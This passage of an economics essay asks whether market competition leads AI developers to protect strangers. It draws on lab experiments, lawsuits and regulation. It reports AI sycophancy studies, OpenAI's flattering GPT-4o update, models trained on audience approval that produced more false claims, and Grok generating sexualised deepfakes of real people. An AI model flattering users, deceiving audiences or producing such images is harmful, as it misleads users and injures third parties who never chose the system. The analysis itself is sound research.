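Victims and governments have turned to existing law instead. In December 2025 the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's delusions before he killed her. She was not a customer herself. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly over information that ChatGPT had allegedly given to school shooters, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October,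 alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models that the company can't ensure are aligned with human values.

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They argue that the companies created a public nuisance, a wrong against the community at large, and therefore broke California's law against unfair competition. To show that they were harmed themselves, the nonprofits say they had to divert money and staff from other work. They ask the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

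A victory would produce an order to stop, which resembles a minimum standard that nobody can yet meet, imposed by a judge instead of a regulator. A damages award, by contrast, would put a price on harm and leave each developer to decide which safeguards are worth their cost. The case also relies heavily on harm that hasn't happened, which is awkward for a court but unavoidable if the feared disaster would leave no one able to sue.

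### Objections

Arba Kokalari, who led the European Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, thinks Europe needs less AI regulation, and there is evidence that liability can discourage useful products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants and suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits in the early 1990s. Innovation then fell sharply among their customers, the implant makers. AI developers also sell a general-purpose input to thousands of other firms, and they might respond to liability by refusing to serve hospitals.

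But Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect elsewhere. When American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, companies patented fewer medical devices, presumably because their customers had less reason to pay for safer ones. Guerreiro and colleagues also give an example in which society can test a system and withdraw it, and so prefers a far more novel one than an unregulated developer would build. So liability can push research towards safety without reducing the total amount of research, but its effect depends on whether the firm that pays can also prevent the harm.

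The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China. Guerreiro and colleagues find that national liability and testing rules work without international agreement when harm stays within a country, but not when it crosses borders, as harm from a pathogen or a cyberattack would.

Another complaint is that rules favour large firms. A $2 million safety audit costs $2 per customer for a developer with a million customers and $200 for one with ten thousand. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise investment in safety, but that strict ones cut profits and may drive a provider out of the market. Liability can instead favour small firms, because a small firm can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid while a large one has to pay in full. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but it would burden small firms heavily by charging them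 for harm they could otherwise leave unpaid.

Exempting small developers isn't safe either, because fraudsters could use their products. It makes more sense to base the rules on how dangerous the product is. Even a five-person voice-cloning company would then need the audit, which a firm selling bookkeeping software could avoid.

The strongest objection is that regulators may understand AI no better than buyers do. But a regulator can at least demand access to an unreleased model and hire people to attack it, which an ordinary buyer can't do. It can also act on the results even if some buyers don't care about them. It may still choose the wrong tests, and a bad standard binds every developer at once, so the mistake spreads further than one buyer's bad purchase.

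Under strict liability, the authorities need to know less. A court that can link a patient's injury to a product doesn't have to know how the developer should have trained the model. The developer does know, and liability gives it a reason to find the cheapest fix. The court gets its evidence only after the injury, which is soon enough for frequent, traceable accidents. But a regulator has to test models beforehand to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, even if the tests are imperfect.

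## Will buyers pay to protect strangers?

The $4 safeguard in the running example saves its buyer $1 and strangers $20. Buyers who fully understand it will pay for it if s, the weight they give to a stranger's dollar relative to their own, is at least 0.15. Economists have estimated s in small laboratory markets, where they can create real harm and know its exact size.

### A market with a victim in the room

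Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built the market that most later experiments copy. Students in Zurich played in groups of 16, with six sellers, five buyers and five third parties who could only watch. In each round, every seller set a price for one unit of a product worth 50 points to any buyer. The harmful version cost the seller nothing to make but took 60 points from a third party, while the harmless version cost the seller 10. Buyers, in random order, each chose one of the remaining offers or none. After 24 rounds, the experimenters drew one at random and paid everyone in cash for that round. Bartling and Weber (2013) describe the design in an earlier working paper with the same title.

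The harmless product made up 44% of sales, and its share held steady as players gained experience. Selfish players would have traded only the harmful product, at a price close to zero. Each sale of the harmful product leaves the group worse off, because the third party loses 60 points and the traders have only 50 to share. The harmless product sold for 2.7 points more than the harmful one in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six, when buyers were covering about half of its extra 10-point cost and sellers were absorbing the rest.

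Bartling and Weber also ran the market with eight sellers instead of six. In two other versions, buyers saw only prices but could press a button to learn which products were harmful, for free in one version and for 1 point in the other. A separate group of students chose among the same sets of payoffs with no mention of buying or selling. The experimenters used all these choices to estimate how much people valued their own points relative to the third party's. The ratio was about 11 to 1 in the original market, which makes s about 0.09.

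| Version | Harmless choices | Estimated s | What a buyer with that s would pay for the $4 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers | 44% | 0.09 | $2.77 |
| Eight sellers | 54% | 0.10 | $3.08 |
| Harm hidden, free to look | 40% | 0.09 | $2.71 |
| Harm hidden, 1 point to look | 40% | 0.04 | $1.84 |
| Same payoffs, no market | 54% | 0.12 | $3.47 |

The last column is the buyer's own $1 plus s times $20. None of the offers reaches $4, so a developer facing average buyers like these would leave the safeguard out.

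The harmless product still won nearly half the laboratory market, partly because people differed. In the second half of the experiment, 29% of buyers chose it whenever they had a choice, and 23% never did. Among sellers, 26% offered only the harmless product. Sellers' willingness to give up profit mattered a great deal because it lowered what buyers had to pay. A buyer who pays 4.8 points to spare someone a loss of 60 needs to give that loss only 0.08 times the weight of their own, but a buyer who had to cover the full 10 points would need to give it 0.17 times.

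Adding two sellers lowered prices, but the harmless product's share rose from 44% to 54%, a change too small to be statistically significant. Shleifer's argument about child labour implies that the share should have fallen, because tougher competition would drive out sellers who cared about third parties. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers who paid less overall could better afford the harmless product. This is good evidence against the idea that competition always drives out concern for strangers. But each seller could sell only one unit a round, so a seller of the harmful product could not take the whole market by undercutting the others. An AI developer with enough computing power can serve its rivals' customers as well as its own.

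### The button

Buyers checked which products were harmful 73% of the time when checking was free, and 42% of the time when it cost 1 point, a fiftieth of what the product was worth to them. Those who didn't check usually bought the harmful product, and most of those who paid to check bought the harmless one.

The estimated s also fell by half when there was a one-point fee for looking. The fee probably led many students to stop finding out whom they were hurting, rather than to care half as much about the third party. That would lower λ, the share of a safeguard's value that buyers recognise. If s stayed at 0.09, λ must have been about 0.47, close to the share of buyers who looked.

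Every buyer in this experiment could pay a trivial price to learn the truth immediately from a source that was always accurate. Buyers can't check a credence quality this way. A podcaster, for example, can't pay 25 centimes to find out whether a voice-cloning company looks for fraud on its other accounts. The 40% share is therefore a generous estimate for the AI market, because some of the students paid for information that AI buyers couldn't get.

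### Concern depends on the setting

The published article adds a second study, which compares Switzerland with China. In that study, the harmless product won 48% of sales in the Swiss markets and 16% in the Chinese ones, according to *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2022), which found similar shares in its own replication. Yet students in the two countries showed equal concern for others when they made similar choices outside a market. So s depends partly on what people think is normal for a customer, and an estimate from Zurich may be a poor guide to AI buyers elsewhere. The published article also concludes that people in both studies cared less about others in the market than outside it, a difference that was small and not always significant in the working paper.

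If norms matter, talking about them might change what people buy. Bartling, Valero and colleagues let participants chat online for eight minutes before trading began:

| Before trading | Harmless share, Switzerland | Harmless share, China |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | about 50% | 15% |
| Everyone talks before learning their roles | 96% | 59% |
| Everyone talks, knowing their roles | 87% | 49% |
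| Only buyers and sellers talk | 92% | 37% |

Even conversations that excluded the victims made a large difference. Afterward, participants expected others to care about the harm and to act on it. In a later version, which used donations to a tree-planting charity in place of a victim in the room, participants could skip the discussion or leave early. Most took part, but the harmless product sold no better than it did without a discussion. They heard fewer arguments for buying responsibly than participants in any other version. AI customers can also ignore a debate about strangers, so a public campaign may affect them much less than eight minutes of compulsory discussion affected students.

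Income also matters. Shleifer expected richer societies to pay more for ethical conduct. Bartling, Valero and Weber tested this in *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?* by raising some buyers' incomes partway through the experiment. Those buyers chose less harmful products, but the effect was clear only for very large increases, roughly the size of China's growth in income per person between 2006 and 2017. Sellers also raised their markups on the less harmful products, so part of the extra money went to them instead of reducing harm.

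Some evidence suggests that generosity in laboratory games reflects more than a wish to look good to the experimenter. Students who favour responsible products in these games also tend to pay more for them in real shops, according to work that Bartling, Valero and colleagues cite. The political scientist Jens Hainmueller and two co-authors put Fair Trade labels on coffee in an American grocery chain, and sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10% higher than with a meaningless label. But many buyers of the cheaper coffee wouldn't pay much for the Fair Trade label, as its sales fell by 30% when the researchers raised the labelled coffee's price by 9%.

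### Does trading wear concern down?

In a more disturbing experiment in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students in Germany €10 to let a laboratory mouse be gassed. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed, so a student who refused the money saved one. When students decided alone, 46% took the €10. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, with the mouse dying if they agreed, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did, and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

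Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They said markets give people an excuse, "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will" (*Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values*, 2013), which is Dewatripont and Tirole's replacement logic. Breyer and Weimann replied in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014) that the results could be read exactly the opposite way.

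A simpler problem with the mouse experiment is that students who decided alone did so once, while those in the market traded for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate the 60 francs that pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

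| | Decided without a market | Bargained in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a large effect, while the market had almost none. Part of the repetition effect comes from the scoring, because the ten-round figures use the lowest sum each person accepted in any round. With each person's median instead, the figures are 57.1% without a market and 56.6% with one, still well above the one-round results. Most participants changed their minds at least once, and the researchers suggest that a generous choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to a selfish one in another.

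AI is often sold by monthly subscription, so customers also choose repeatedly between careful and careless developers. Someone who would reject a careless developer if asked once may give in at the fourth renewal if the careful one is slower or costs more. This worry is an extrapolation from evidence about students and leprosy surgery, but it is more plausible than the idea that buying things corrupts people.

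*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), the largest test of competition itself, found a small effect. For the study, 45 research teams each designed their own experiment, and 18,123 people took part. On average, competition made behaviour less moral by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the true effect varied a lot between designs. If the effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimate, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. About half the teams measured cheating or deception, which has little to do with paying more for a safer product, so the average is only a rough guide to how AI buyers would behave.

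### One customer among millions

Buyers who care about strangers may still doubt that their own purchases help. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that this doubt is partly justified, even in a very large market.

Suppose he gives up one unit of a harmful product. Demand falls slightly, so the price falls slightly, and other people buy a little more. The price change gets smaller as the market grows, but the number of people responding to it grows at the same rate, so the offset never disappears. For each unit he gives up, total output falls by

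S′ / (S′ − D′)

S′ is the change in supply when the price rises by a dollar, and D′ is the change in demand, which is negative. If a $1 rise leads suppliers to make 100 more units and customers to buy 100 fewer, the fraction is 100/200. By giving up one unit, he then prevents only half a unit of harm.

The same thing can happen when he switches to a cleaner product instead of giving one up. His purchase raises the clean product's price, which leads someone else to switch back to the dirty one. Suppose this cancels half the benefit of choosing the AI developer with the $4 safeguard. A fully informed buyer with an s of 0.2 who understands the offset counts only $10 of the $20 saved, so he offers $3 instead of $5. That is less than the safeguard costs, so it is no longer supplied. In Kaufmann and colleagues' most extreme case, the clean and dirty products sell at the same price, and caring buyers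 behave exactly as selfish ones would.

The offset is probably weaker for AI in normal times. A developer with spare computing power can accept new customers without raising its price, so no existing customer has to leave when a caring buyer joins. In the formula, S′ is very large and the fraction is close to 1. But when chips are scarce, a careful developer that gains one customer may have to ration access or raise prices for the others.

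Many people don't expect an offset. Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers about goods such as fuel, meat and electricity. About 54% thought that cutting their own consumption would cut the total by the same amount, while 38% expected a smaller effect, often because they thought one person was too small to matter. In a market for a single harmful product, the first group's mistake helps strangers, because people who overestimate their influence cut back more. If buyers can choose between a clean and a dirty product, the mistake can do harm, because someone who buys large amounts of the clean one without guilt may push others towards the dirty one.

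AI may also spread its harm thinly, costing thousands of people a few dollars each. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Valero, Weber and Bartling, 2017) found only a slight difference in behavior between harm concentrated on one participant and harm divided among many. This is mildly encouraging, because buyers might be expected to ignore small, scattered losses more easily than one person's ruin. But the laboratory groups were still small, and buyers knew about the people who would be harmed.

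### Cars that spare pedestrians

Self-driving cars offer a more direct test, because the same AI system protects both its buyer and strangers and may have to choose between them. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016). In their first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

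Another survey asked people how likely they would be to buy such a car, after imagining themselves in it with a family member and with 10 or 20 pedestrians in its path. People still praised the car that would sacrifice its passengers and were happy for it to be on the road, but they didn't want to own it. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma because people would like others to buy the self-sacrificing car.

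Taken literally, the answers imply a low s. Someone who won't sacrifice himself and a relative in the car to save 20 strangers on the road, and who values the relative's life as much as his own, gives each stranger less than a tenth of the weight he gives himself. This happens to be close to the Zurich estimate, but the students in Zurich were giving up a few points, while the people in the survey were imagining their own deaths. Neither group was buying a car.

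The result is also less uniform than people often suggest. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that people who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the one that minimised casualties, and most car journeys carry only the driver. Perhaps the respondents cared more about protecting their families than themselves, but that kind of concern for others does not protect pedestrians.

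The obvious remedy for a social dilemma is a rule that binds everyone. Such a rule can stop buyers from choosing a less considerate new product, but they can still decide not to buy a new one. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) recounts that respondents disapproved of laws requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers and said such laws would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule meant to save pedestrians in rare dilemmas could lead to deaths by keeping people in their old cars.

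Most AI safeguards burden the buyer much less. A consent check makes a podcaster wait a minute, and better emergency braking protects pedestrians without endangering the driver. The car surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether buyers would accept small burdens. They are better evidence that approval is a poor guide to purchases, and that a developer who asked customers whether AI should protect strangers would probably get misleadingly favorable answers.

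### What people will pay for in AI

For a 2022 paper, the political scientists Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert showed more than 1,000 Germans pairs of imaginary AI assistants that differed in cost and other features, and inferred from their choices how much they valued each feature. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small extra cost cancelled out that appeal. They hardly cared how much energy the assistant used.

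An explanation helps the user, while wasted electricity mostly harms other people, so the pattern fits a market in which b counts for more than s. It doesn't prove that buyers would be equally indifferent to fraud or violence, because energy use is an abstract harm and one person's assistant uses little energy. People might pay more to avoid helping someone steal from a pensioner.

A much larger test took place outside any survey in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Calls to abandon ChatGPT spread online. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on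 28 February at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and Anthropic's Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store.

AI customers can react quickly to how a company treats other people, or at least to how they think it treats them. But the size of the reaction is easy to overstate. A one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users stayed away, and a chart position based on new downloads doesn't measure lasting use.

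Users also gave up little by switching, only some saved conversations and a familiar product, because both companies offered a free version and a subscription at about $20 a month. Even a very small s can justify that. Many users also had reasons besides protecting strangers, since surveillance of Americans could include them, and some disliked the administration. The episode shows that s, or something like it, is above zero for many people, but not whether they would have paid $4 a month more.

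Meanwhile, one large buyer, the Pentagon, objected to limits that Anthropic had set partly for other people's benefit. Its contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, about what 830,000 people pay for a year's subscription at $20 a month. A safeguard can have a negative b for such a customer, and a developer that loses that customer has to win over a great many sympathetic individuals to replace the revenue.

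Users were responding to a company's public refusal of a powerful customer, and the news reached even people who had never read an AI policy. Less visible facts were harder to act on. OpenAI said its agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. An ordinary subscriber couldn't tell how far the two companies' terms really differed, or whether anyone would enforce them. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally arguably mattered more to strangers than the choice of chatbot did, but it didn't stop people from downloading Claude.

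## Does competition make sellers side with customers against others?

Some buyers won't pay for a safeguard, and others want it removed, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. If buyers who want it removed can easily switch sellers, competition should push sellers to side with them. The clearest evidence of this comes from garages.

### Lenient garages

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to run it. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, although he can get a year's exemption if he spends more than $450 and the car still fails. A garage that passes a car that should fail saves the driver the cost of repairs. The exhaust harms the people who breathe it, and they have no say in which garage he picks.

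The garage has its own reason to pass the owner's car, which is to keep his service and repair business. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charged for such work was gross profit. Owners were 11% less likely to return the following year to a garage that had failed their car, according to *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013).

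Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 New York facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. The researchers counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. The difference rose to 0.089 points after they controlled for the neighbourhood, the year, and each car's mileage, age, make and model.

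Only 7% of cars failed, so 0.07 percentage points is about one in every hundred cars that should fail. The true share is probably a little lower, because garages were already passing some cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first rival seems to have about three times the effect of the average one.

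Pass rates might be higher where there are more garages because the cars there are cleaner, or because mechanics learn tricks from their neighbours. To check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that seemed to test only their owners' fleets, such as a police department's cars or an electric utility's vans. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

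A stricter test rule for cars from model year 2001 onwards gives better evidence of cheating. A mechanic can turn off a car's warning light by clearing its stored fault codes just before the test. This also resets the readiness indicators, which show whether the car's computer has had time to check the engine. The indicators are set again only after a good deal of driving. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so clearing the codes worked better on the older cars. One more rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency of any kind, but that doesn't easily explain why the effect on newer cars was close to zero.

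With no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages. But each extra rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage, so new garages with five rivals were more lenient than established ones. Four in ten new garages stopped testing within a year. Unable to attract drivers with an introductory price, new garages could attract them by passing their cars.

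Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't definitively proved causation, since garages choose where to open. The fixed price also makes this market unusually bad for outsiders, because Dewatripont and Tirole's reassuring result about competition doesn't hold when prices can't change.

Better information would not help the people breathing the exhaust. Suppose that an honest test costs the driver of a dirty car $450 in repairs and costs the garage nothing extra. He will choose an honest garage only if s·h is at least $450. With the s of 0.09 from the Zurich experiments, his exhaust would have to do at least $5,000 of harm. If it does less, telling him which garages are honest only helps him avoid them. Inspection may have limited the cheating, but it didn't stop it. In 2010 the state audited every facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

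### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

A man who has fallen out with his sister asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. He is the customer. His sister did not choose the chatbot and isn't in the conversation to correct his version of events. If the model wrongly tells him that he did nothing to regret, he gets a pleasant answer and doesn't apologize to her. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or approve of its user more than is warranted.

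Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models approved 47% of the time. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the newer ones may be either more or less sycophantic.

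Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model.

| After approval, compared with disapproval | First imagined quarrels | Second imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
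|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Even so, participants rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments with reported percentages they were 13% more willing to return to the model. Some described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI than when they believed a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

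These are answers on a seven-point scale. The experiments didn't record whether anyone apologised in real life or paid for one model over another. The letters participants wrote to the other person come closer to behaviour. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the writers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply to compare with, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have owed no apology.

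Unlike the garage study, which compares neighbourhoods, this study also doesn't compare markets with more and fewer AI developers. It shows what users like, and we have to infer that competition will give them more of it. That inference is fairly safe if developers train and select models on users' reactions.

OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of ordinary users liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it followed the users' judgment and released the update.

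The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed its instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing it on Monday, 28 April. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

This episode supports both sides of the argument. Users' ratings probably helped to make the model sycophantic, but OpenAI also cites user feedback among the signals that led it to withdraw the update within days. Obvious flattery bothers the user, so protecting him from it also protects his sister. The milder flattery in the experiments is harder to correct through user feedback, because users mistook it for fairness. It may eventually damage the user's relationship, but only after he has received the compliment. In its explanation, OpenAI discusses the dangers to users,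 such as emotional over-reliance, but does not specifically mention the people they were angry with.

### Training a model to win an audience

Some customers use AI to write for other people. A shop might use a model to write product descriptions, and a candidate might use one to write campaign statements. The shoppers and voters are then outsiders whom the customer wants to persuade.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product from its Amazon description. Another AI model played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitch. They did the same with statements for political candidates, judged by simulated voters, and with social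 media posts about news stories, judged by simulated users.

The more elaborate method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how it changed the models. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task and model | Trained version's win rate | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
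| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. No customer asked for lies, but the training kept whatever the audience preferred, including messages that contained falsehoods.

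The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger than it is. The 189% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Lying was also only weakly linked to winning. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly more popular. In one example, a trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, which might help to sell it. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, which looks more like carelessness than an attempt to persuade.

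El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. But neither these people nor the simulated customers received the product. A real shopper who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, so a shop has some reason to stop its model from making up what a product is made of. It has less reason to correct a claim that the shopper can't check, such as one about how the factory treats its workers.

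### Undressed photographs on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that people without an account could also become targets, because anyone could upload their picture.

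Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated more than three million sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

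A voice-cloning customer can't see whether the company looks for fraud, but everyone on X could see what Grok was doing, so credence qualities can't explain why it kept producing the images. Users wanted the images, and xAI wasn't trying to attract the people in the photographs.

The company did well by the usual commercial measures. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the images. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that worldwide downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. Some of the people who downloaded it were presumably curious about the scandal or wanted Grok for something else.

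Siddiqui and colleagues report, based on company documents and interviews with former employees, that xAI loosened its rules on sexual material during 2025 in a push for more users, and that Musk promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. For most of 2025, two or three people at xAI worked on preventing major harms, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals.

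Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so its developer, like a new garage, had reason to offer what established sellers wouldn't. The biggest AI companies usually placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people. Competition therefore did not make every developer as lax as Grok's, but one lax developer was enough to harm the people targeted.

### What stopped it

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 8 January, X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But as The Nation (2026) observed, X was now selling its deepfake generator as part of an $8 monthly subscription. Charging deters casual users but gives the seller income from more determined ones.

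Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Days later, after criticism from the British government and campaigners, X announced that Grok would stop undressing real people in images where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the new restrictions on Grok's X account did not extend to its separate app or website. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app.

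In that announcement, xAI limited its response to countries with a suitable law. It would have had no reason to do so if it had been acting out of concern for the people in the photographs, or responding to customers who shared that concern. The limit looks much more like a response to k, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for. Public anger probably mattered too, but its effect can't be separated from that of the governments' reaction. There is no sign that X gave way because users were leaving.

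In March, a court in Amsterdam went further and banned the companies from using Grok to undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, had sued, and the court doubted that the companies' new measures worked. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that the court also forbade xAI to offer Grok on X while in breach of the order. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

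Offlimits, the winning side, argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. xAI may not agree. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform. The British MP Jess Asato then asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards, Stanciuc reported in July in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026).

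Regulators have been slower than the Dutch court. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its October update, with no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it has to prove its case first.

The European Commission also hadn't finished its own investigation when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service. None of the three annual reports X had filed assessed Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

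The law took months to do what a filter could have done on the first day, even though the harm was visible. But the threat of legal action may have worked faster, since X imposed its first restriction a day before Ofcom's deadline.

### Customers or rivals

Some of Grok's users did not want it to block requests to undress people in images. Developers also drop safeguards that users would never notice, because they are afraid of falling behind. One way to tell these two pressures apart is to ask whether a safeguard makes the product worse or delays it. The block would make Grok worse for those users, whereas a pause in training delays the next product without changing the current one.

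*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, July 2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Pressure to be first explains that decision much better than pressure from customers does, because the promise didn't make Claude less useful in everyday use. The racing models predict this kind of retreat, though one company's decision can't confirm them.

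OpenAI's conduct later in the year is evidence to the contrary. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access.

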